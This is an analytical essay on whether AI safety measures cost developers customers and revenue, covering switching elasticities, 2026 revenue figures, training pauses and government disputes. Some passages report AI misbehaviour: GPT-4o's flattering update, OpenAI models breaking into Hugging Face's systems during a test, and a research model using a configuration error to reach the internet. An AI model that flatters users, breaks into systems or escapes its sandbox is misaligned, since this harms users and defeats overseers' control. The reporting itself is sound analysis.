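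The customers aren't typical either. Fradkin notes that OpenRouter's traffic comes disproportionately from programming and from apps in which people chat with invented characters. It doesn't include the use of ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app. A bank that reviews each supplier for months and a programmer who can change models in a few seconds would probably react differently to a safety measure.

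### How much demand a safety measure could lose

The studies can still help show what the loss depends on. A safety measure that inconveniences customers works like a small price rise. If a model costs $3 per million tokens and customers would pay 6 cents more per million to avoid its filter, the filter is equivalent to a 2% price rise. The loss then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%.

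Where the lost use goes also matters. Economists call the fraction that moves to a particular alternative the diversion ratio. Adding up the ratios for all rival developers gives:

Use lost to rivals ≈ elasticity × equivalent price rise × share of lost use that goes to rivals

The table applies the formula to the 2% example.

| Elasticity | Loss if 30% of lost use goes to rivals | Loss if 90% goes to rivals |
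|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 9% |

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity just above one, which corresponds to the first row. But they used day-to-day changes in the prices that different companies charged for hosting the same model, so they didn't measure how customers move between Claude and ChatGPT. They also couldn't fully rule out that demand was affecting prices. Customers who barely react within a day may still leave over a year, once they have had time to rewrite their software.

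Differences between models affect both parts of the formula. Models differ vertically when everyone agrees that one is better, and horizontally when some customers prefer one and some prefer another at the same price. If two models were otherwise identical, adding even a slightly annoying filter to one could send nearly all its customers to the other. Demirer and colleagues found clear differences of both kinds. Different models led in different uses, so many customers would lose something they valued by switching.

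Customers can also stop using one of a developer's models without leaving the developer. Fradkin's results suggest that customers treat Claude models mainly as substitutes for each other. If Anthropic puts a burdensome restriction on only its newest model, some customers may stay with an older Claude model, as they could when Anthropic introduced its data retention rule for Fable. But the evidence comes from customers moving to a better model, so it doesn't show that customers would accept a worse Claude model to avoid a restriction. They might instead look for an equally good model from another developer.

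A safer developer's risk of losing customers probably depends on what they use its models for. Programmers on OpenRouter mostly chose models close to the best available, so they had few equally good alternatives. People used much less capable models for role-play, a category in which Aubakirova and colleagues include adult content. A developer with strict content rules would therefore probably lose these users, because the rules affect what they want and many other models are good enough for them.

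The formula describes small inconveniences that affect everyone, so it doesn't fit a filter whose false refusals mostly affect one profession, such as biologists.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues show

Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company and earns more than OpenAI, which might suggest that customers favour safer developers. The table compares the two companies' results for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's come from a person familiar with what it told investors, as reported in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

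| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | About 12 times as much | Nearly three times as much |

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on factors such as which company controls the customer relationship.

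OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent sales projected over a year, was $50 billion by its own method but $70 billion by one meant to match Anthropic's. If the same ratio held for the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue for that quarter would rise from $10 billion to $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from 70% to about 21%. This adjustment is rough, because the mix of sales may have been different in that quarter.

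Even a perfectly measured lead wouldn't show that customers were paying for safety, since many chose Claude for its coding. Both companies also test their models and filter requests, so comparing them doesn't show how a developer with safety measures fares against one without any.

Critics of safety measures could point instead to Anthropic's slowdown. Its revenue growth fell to 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz suggests that the data retention rule for Fable may have contributed, but the other causes he suggests, including a possible seasonal dip in use, are not safety measures.

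Anthropic also cut prices on new models and gave contractual discounts, which together reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue would have grown by 52% without these reductions if customers had used the models just as much. They might have used them less at the old prices, so the true effect was probably smaller. The Straits Times likewise attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers, but it doesn't mention safety.

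OpenAI and Anthropic grew at almost the same rate that quarter, with Anthropic no longer growing faster. This comparison of growth depends less on accounting methods, because a company that counts its sales the same way each quarter can still measure its own growth accurately.

A safety measure could still have cost Anthropic a lot. If the data retention rule had reduced its third-quarter revenue by 5%, the loss would have been about $890 million, and growth without the rule would have been 54% instead of 47%. That seven-point difference is small compared with the fall from 144%, so nobody could detect it from the totals. Figures for existing customers have the same problem. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. If a safety measure had cut their spending by 5%, the figure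 without it would have been about 947%, and either figure would look exceptionally high.

### Consumers who preferred the less safe product

Consumers and businesses differ in whether they pay and in what they want. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that around 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business clients. OpenAI began mainly as a consumer business, but its president said in November 2026 that businesses now provided most of its revenue (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and OpenAI started showing them advertisements in February 2026, which gives it the incentive Dario Amodei described to make its product addictive. That incentive was still modest in August, when advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

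OpenAI had already seen how pleasing users can conflict with safety. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account, explains that a small number of users had tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other test results and the users' response were good.

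The training itself may have been part of the cause. OpenAI had started rewarding the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and it concluded that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a developer that trains on their approval can unintentionally make its model less safe.

OpenAI's comparison of two versions of the same model among its own users is some of the strongest evidence that a safer product can be less popular, because the company, brand and prices were the same for both groups. But the test was short, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much users preferred the new, more flattering version. Once millions of people had it, many complained about its flattery or made fun of it. A model can therefore do well in a trial of a few days and still drive customers away over a year.

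A similar conflict followed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. Many users protested that they had lost a warm companion, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to the old model again. Some users were clearly willing to pay for the more flattering model. However, GPT-5 differed in many other ways, and technical problems at launch made it seem less capable than it was. People were also angry that a model they relied on had disappeared without warning, and they might have been almost as angry if OpenAI had replaced a safer model with a more flattering one.

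The protests over GPT-4o also made demand for it look larger than it was. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then only subscribers could choose it, and they had to select it themselves, so the figure understates how many people would have liked to use it. But most users had evidently accepted the change. A developer that looks only at complaints would overestimate the competitive cost of a safety measure, because satisfied users have little reason to post.

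A scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave consumers a reason to leave a less careful developer. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. xAI then restricted the feature.

Grok's use in the United States grew despite the scandal. The research firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, the month of the scandal, as Reuters reported in February 2026. That rise of 3.8 percentage points compares with an average of 1.1 points a month between January 2025, when the share was 1.9%, and December.

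Grok's growth in market share despite the scandal counts against the idea that consumers quickly punish a developer for unsafe conduct, but it doesn't show that the scandal helped Grok. Musk's social network, X, includes and promotes Grok, which could explain much of the growth. The news may have made people curious, and some may have come for the feature that caused the outrage. Grok might also have grown faster without the scandal. Market share doesn't measure revenue. If 100,000 people try a free chatbot and one company cancels a $10 million contract, the developer's share of users goes up while its income goes down.

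### What failures cost businesses

Businesses have more reason to avoid an unsafe model, because they bear part of the loss when it fails in front of their own customers. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at publicly listed companies and found that such failures reduced the companies' market value. The losses were larger for smaller companies and in more recent years. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

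Investors reacted most strongly to accuracy failures and less strongly to the others. This matters for the argument that safety pays, because most work on accuracy is ordinary product work rather than a safety measure. A business with these investors' priorities would pay most for accuracy and less for fairness.

A sample of 120 events is small for an event study. If share prices varied as much here as in Muktadir-Al-Mukit's much larger study of misconduct, the study could detect an average loss only if it was about 0.8% or more. If the events were split evenly between the four types, the average loss for each type would have to be about 1.6% to be detectable. The overall finding is therefore more reliable than the ranking. The study also covers failures, which can happen to careful companies through bad luck and so don't necessarily indicate a lack of safety measures.

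Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, measured how investors valued protection before anything went wrong. They used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made investors think about both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and compared companies by their existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. They left out technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than develop it.

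Over the following two weeks, share prices in the lowest-rated fifth of companies fell by 2.9% relative to what the researchers would otherwise have expected, while those in the highest-rated fifth rose by about 1%. The gap was larger for companies with more exposure to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially the protection of private data. Both patterns make it less likely that investors simply preferred well-run companies.

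Ceccarelli and Wang explain the pattern with a model in which a company's chance of a serious incident depends on how much it uses AI and how well it manages social risks:

Chance of an incident = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the chance of an incident without any AI, z is how heavily the company uses AI, and s is how well it manages the risks, with z and s both between 0 and 1. η sets how dangerous AI is for a company that manages those risks badly. If η is 10% and the company uses AI as heavily as possible, raising s from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance of an incident by 7.5 percentage points. Raising s from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only another 2.5 points.

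Squaring the last term is an assumption, but the share prices fit it. The lowest-rated fifth of companies did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, while the differences among the better-rated companies were small. If buyers of AI models react the same way, a developer could lose a lot by being clearly the least safe but gain little by being the safest. Customers would then hardly reward any developer for going further once all of them met a decent standard.

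Among the companies most exposed to AI, an investor who bought the lowest-rated and bet against the highest-rated would later have gained about 55%, from January 2023 to December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as a reward for taking on the risk of a serious incident. On this view, low-rated companies have to offer investors higher returns, so raising money costs them more. But investors may instead have exaggerated the danger in 2022 and then corrected their mistake.

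Analysts' earnings forecasts don't settle the question. After ChatGPT's release, they changed similarly for high-rated and low-rated companies, which fits the view that investors were worried about rare disasters rather than ordinary profits. But it also means analysts didn't expect better-protected companies to earn more in a normal year.

All the companies in the main test were also reacting to the same event in the same two weeks. If investors were selling a particular kind of share for another reason, hundreds of share prices could have moved together, making the result look more certain than it was. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the test around November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Press reports linked the dismissal to disagreements over safety. Low-rated companies again did worse, mainly those with high exposure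 to AI.

These two studies concern companies that use AI, so they show why a business might want a safer model but don't show that it buys one. A business can also protect itself by adding its own filters, having employees check the answers or keeping AI away from sensitive work. If these measures cost less than switching to a safer developer, the business may care a great deal about safety and still choose a model for how well it writes code.

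Surveys are a more direct way to learn buyers' preferences, but the companies that run them often have a stake in the answers. Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 people who choose AI models for businesses in mid-2025. It found that 11% had changed supplier in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had made no change. It concluded that performance was the main reason for changing.

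Menlo benefits if investors believe that Anthropic's customers are loyal, but Fradkin had found similar behaviour among Claude users without relying on what buyers said. If the 11% is roughly right, a safety measure could have driven at most about 11% of these customers to another supplier that year. The share of revenue lost could be higher, because the largest customers may be the ones that leave, and others may keep the same supplier but send more of their work elsewhere.

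## What delays, withheld models and conflicts with government cost

Most customers tolerate occasional false refusals, but they might be less patient with a developer that has nothing new to sell. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models and paused training, and the US government restricted Anthropic twice. According to the race argument, a developer in this position will fall behind and then find it hard to catch up.

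| Event | Dates | What most customers could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | From February 27 | Every Claude model |
| Anthropic keeps Mythos off general sale | April 7 to June 9 | Claude Opus models |
| Export directive leads Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 to July 1 | Every other Claude model |
| OpenAI pauses some training, twice | August to October | Every model already released |
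| Anthropic delays training its next model | November to January 2027 or later | Every model already released |

### Nine weeks without a general release

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public, so that the software industry would have time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Instead it gave access to more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software and promised $100 million in usage credits (Startup Intros, 2026).

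Anthropic gave up a large advantage in coding by withholding Mythos Preview from general release. Coding is the main reason many businesses choose Claude. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on a standard coding test, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, the same kind of model with safeguards added, to the general public.

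Anthropic had estimated that other developers would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly*. OpenAI needed much less time. Its GPT-5.5, released on April 23, was about as capable as Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic therefore lost much of its cybersecurity lead before it had sold Mythos Preview to the public.

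Yet its revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, to roughly $11.5 billion. Because of the export directive, the public could buy a Mythos-class model for only about three days of the quarter. A developer can evidently grow very fast for three months while the public cannot buy its best model.

The quarter's results don't show how much faster Anthropic would have grown with Mythos on sale. Customers still got a better model than Opus 4.6 in April, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Mythos was also very expensive to serve, according to a draft Anthropic announcement that leaked in March, so the company might have sold little of it even without the security concerns. The $100 million in credits was a more definite expense, but it was less than 1% of that quarter's revenue, and the computing behind the credits probably cost Anthropic less than the list price.

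### An illustration of a one-month delay

Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or $5.6 billion a month. If a developer with the same revenue gets 80% of it from model versions less than six months old, releasing its models a month late puts about $4.5 billion at risk.

Some customers will wait, meaning that they keep spending the same amount on the developer's older models until the new one arrives. The rest take this spending to a rival:

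Lost revenue = monthly revenue from recent models × share of customers who don't wait × months they stay away

| Share of customers who wait | Loss if the others return after one month | Loss if they return after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | $45 million | $270 million |
| 90% | $450 million | $2.7 billion |
| 75% | $1.1 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 50% | $2.2 billion | $13.4 billion |

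These figures are illustrative, not an estimate of what any delay cost Anthropic. They assume all customers spend the same amount and revenue would otherwise have stayed level.

Nobody has measured how many customers wait for a delayed model, but the evidence on switching suggests that most would. In Menlo Ventures' survey, 11% of business buyers changed supplier in a year, or about 1% a month. If a month's delay doubled that rate, an extra 1% would leave, as in the second row. But developers were releasing models regularly that year, and customers might be less patient with a developer that had fallen visibly behind.

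The formula also leaves out new business. If the late model would have raised monthly revenue by 10%, the developer loses another $560 million even if every existing customer waits. The loss of new business could be the larger one in a market where many companies are choosing their first supplier. That may be why Anthropic's delay of the first Claude in 2022 was so expensive. OpenAI used those months to make ChatGPT the product most people tried first. A short delay in 2026 carries no comparable risk for a company with thousands of business customers.

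Lost revenue is also larger than lost profit, because the developer doesn't pay for the computing that the lost customers would have used. A developer that is short of chips can use the freed capacity to serve other customers.

### OpenAI's pauses

A developer that pauses training can still sell its existing models, so any loss comes months later, when the next model is late or weaker than it would have been.

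On August 7 OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers, on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.

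Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In September he acknowledged that the new focus on safety would have downsides but thought they were worth accepting, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

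The pause caused no obvious immediate loss. By September 11, five weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). At that point, a shortage of computing power was limiting its sales more than a lack of new models. The pause may even have helped OpenAI if it could use any of the chips from the suspended training run to serve customers.

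OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had resumed training by October 24, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic was selling Fable 5 throughout the August pause, so OpenAI's customers had a strong alternative. OpenAI's revenue still grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter. That is only weak evidence that the pauses did little to hurt OpenAI's business, because customers were paying for models that OpenAI had trained earlier. The effect of the suspended run would show up in 2027, when it would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else OpenAI and its rivals do before then.

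It is also unclear how much of the lost time was due to safety measures. A company whose models have just broken into another company's systems has to repair its test environment whatever its views on safety, if only to avoid being sued. The two-week pause was partly for such repairs, but keeping the largest run on hold while smaller ones went ahead looks more like extra caution.

### Anthropic's training delay

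On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its parameters. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects including alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

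The announcement surprised some close observers. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI had already resumed its own training. On the day of Amodei's announcement, it proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down has competitive costs.

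The delay is too recent to have affected sales, but investors could react at once. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day. If investors had expected the delay to hurt the company badly, the price should have fallen.

This is an event study with one event, and the share price was very unstable. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days. The shares had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before, and an 8% rise to $98.85 implies that they had recovered to about $91.50 before the announcement, a gain of at least 10% within days. The same essay proposed legislation that would slow every American developer, and investors may have been reacting to that. The rise makes it less likely that investors expected a disaster, but it can't show that they expected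 no loss.

Along with the training delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause could cost more than the delay because it directly stops sales of a finished model. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It can sell the model during those two weeks, so the wait would affect sales only if it delayed later models or made them worse.

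### What the AI Futures Project estimated

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how these measures would affect the pace of progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results of its simulations, in which AI systems gradually take over AI research. The forecasters simulated a six-week delay to the pretraining run while all other research and development continued.

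| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a future law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
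| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a future law | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

A 42-day delay shrinks to two or three days because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the company can use them when training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to one model after another. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay.

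The forecasters' estimate of two to three days concerns when dangerous capabilities would arrive. It doesn't measure the competitive cost of Anthropic's delay, which depends partly on which developer has the best model in the month a customer is choosing.

If the release slips by the full six weeks and 90% of customers wait, the developer would lose about $670 million by the earlier formula, even if dangerous capabilities were delayed by only three days. The loss could also be zero if Anthropic made up the time in later stages of training or its rivals were late too.

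How much a delay hurts a developer competitively and how much it postpones dangerous capabilities can even move in opposite directions. If a rival reached dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay wouldn't change when they arrived, but it could greatly weaken Anthropic's competitive position. If every developer delayed by six months, dangerous capabilities might arrive much later without any developer falling behind the others.

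The estimate bears on one part of the race argument, the fear that a small delay grows as AI speeds up AI research. In these simulations, the effect of a single six-week delay nearly disappears. Repeated waits add up, and if Anthropic's rivals didn't adopt them, Anthropic's lead would shrink by the two or four weeks. That matters if developers are only a few months apart, though it is far from ruinous. But the simulations leave out the effect of lost sales on a developer's next budget.

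Critics who want a much longer slowdown argue that these measures change little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a cliff. If he is right, Anthropic's delay is a poor test of the competitive cost of serious caution.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon began over limits on how customers may use Claude. In July 2025 the company signed a two-year agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

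On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

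Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. The appeals court thought the company's financial risk was relatively contained.

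Anthropic had described a much larger potential cost. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a sworn court statement that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. As examples, the company said that one partner had switched to a rival's model, which removed more than $100 million of expected revenue, and that the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions.

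Rao's figure was a forecast that depended on how many customers would avoid Claude to stay on good terms with the government. Anthropic also needed to show the court that it was suffering serious harm, so it had a reason to choose a high number. The designation was narrower than Hegseth had first suggested. Anthropic said the designation covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept offering Claude to their other customers.

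The lost agreement itself was small. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year, about 0.15% of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

The dispute also brought Anthropic customers. On February 28 Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic said it was breaking its record for new sign-ups every day and that paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on February 28 as the day before.

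At $20 a month, about 417,000 new subscribers would replace $100 million a year in Pentagon revenue. But some of the new subscribers would have signed up anyway. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl earlier in February and had just released a new model, while OpenAI had begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Someone who downloads an app in protest may also stop using it within weeks.

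Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April. The dispute did not stop the company from growing, but growth that fast could hide a sizeable loss or gain from it.

### The export directive

Four months later the government disrupted a much larger part of Anthropic's business. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied, according to the statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

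By Anthropic's account, the government worried that people could bypass the safeguards that limited Fable's use in cybersecurity. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government has not published the order, as Just Security notes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders can't check this account.

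Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of Fable, its newest model, at a time when new models usually attract customers quickly. But most customers had barely started using Fable and could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using days earlier. OpenAI had little time to benefit, because the government soon restricted its models too, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

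### Whether political losses are costs of safety

A loss counts as a cost of a safety measure only if the developer would have avoided it by not taking the measure. Anthropic's loss of its agreement with the Pentagon qualifies. The company restricted its product to prevent harm, and it would probably have kept the agreement if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The size of Anthropic's loss is weaker evidence of the restriction's effect, because much of the loss depended on how the government chose to respond. The Pentagon could have just ended the agreement and bought from someone else, and Anthropic would then have lost at most $100 million a year. If Judge Lin was right, the additional harm was punishment for speaking out. OpenAI's agreement also suggests that a developer could obtain similar limits, at least on paper, by negotiating differently. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because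 rivals were ready to replace it. If every leading developer had refused the same two uses, the department would have had to accept the limits or do without the best models.

The export directive mostly fails the test. If the government was worried about weak safeguards, it would have had more reason to act against a developer with none, and a developer with stronger safeguards might have stayed on the market. On that reading, the directive shows that inadequate safety can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

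Caution could still have contributed in two ways. Anthropic had spent two months telling the public how dangerous Mythos-class models were, and a quieter company might have attracted less attention. Officials may also have treated the company more harshly because of the Pentagon dispute. Nobody can tell how much either mattered unless the order becomes public, so counting those three weeks as a cost of safety now would mean assuming that caution caused them.

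## How the cost could be measured credibly

There are far too few leading AI developers to measure the competitive cost of safety by scoring each one on safety and checking whether the safer ones do worse.

### Why comparing developers fails

Suppose the true correlation between safety and financial performance is 0.13, the average that Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh found for corporate responsibility. Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant link if the true link is that strong. The number of companies they need is approximately:

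n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z]², where z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

Here r is the correlation, and z is a transformed version of it whose random error depends only on the number of companies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If r is 0.13, z is 0.1307. Dividing the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, which is 2.8, by 0.1307 gives 21.4. Squaring that and adding 3 gives about 460 companies.

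| True correlation | Companies needed |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8,700 |
| 0.07 | 1,600 |
| 0.13 | 460 |
| 0.18 | 240 |
| 0.36 | 58 |
| 0.85 | 8 |

With eight developers, a study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.85 or more. To be reliably detected, safety would have to account for at least 72% of the variation in performance, leaving 28% or less for model quality, prices, chip supply and everything else.

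A study of eight developers might still find a significant correlation by luck. If the true correlation is 0.13, about 6% of such studies would find one, and about a fifth of those would get its direction wrong. To be significant, a correlation would also have to be at least 0.71 in either direction, more than five times the true figure.

Comparing only a few AI models can show a trade-off that disappears when more are included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early comparison of seven models suggested a trade-off between avoiding harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

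### The problem of scoring safety

Even with hundreds of developers, researchers would need a good measure of safety. The best-known attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The experts considered 37 indicators, and each decided how to weight them. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

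The experts relied mostly on public documents, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company that does little from one that publishes little. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, and one of them is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer would hardly lose customers by answering a survey, so the overall grade mixes measures that cost almost nothing with others that might be expensive.

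The institute also chose the companies largely from a ranking of the most capable models, so a developer that had fallen far behind because of its caution would probably not be in the index. A study that used the index could therefore miss the largest losses. Following the same companies over time wouldn't help much either, because Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's overall grades had not changed since the previous edition and OpenAI's had only slipped from C+ to C.

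Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies publish, but many of them mainly measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the combination of results on which the models differed most, and it captured 71% of the variation between them. The researchers then calculated how closely results on various safety tests correlated with this score. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models got better safety scores.

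| Safety test | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups of people alike | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
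| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability improvement as a safety improvement.

This matters for measuring competitive cost because customers pay for capability. If they cared about nothing else, and capability had a correlation of 0.5 with revenue, a study that used ETHICS as its measure of safety would find a correlation of about 0.41 between safety and revenue (0.82 × 0.5), and one that used the sycophancy test would find about −0.33. Depending on the test, the researchers could conclude that safety raises revenue or lowers it, even though customers were ignoring safety.

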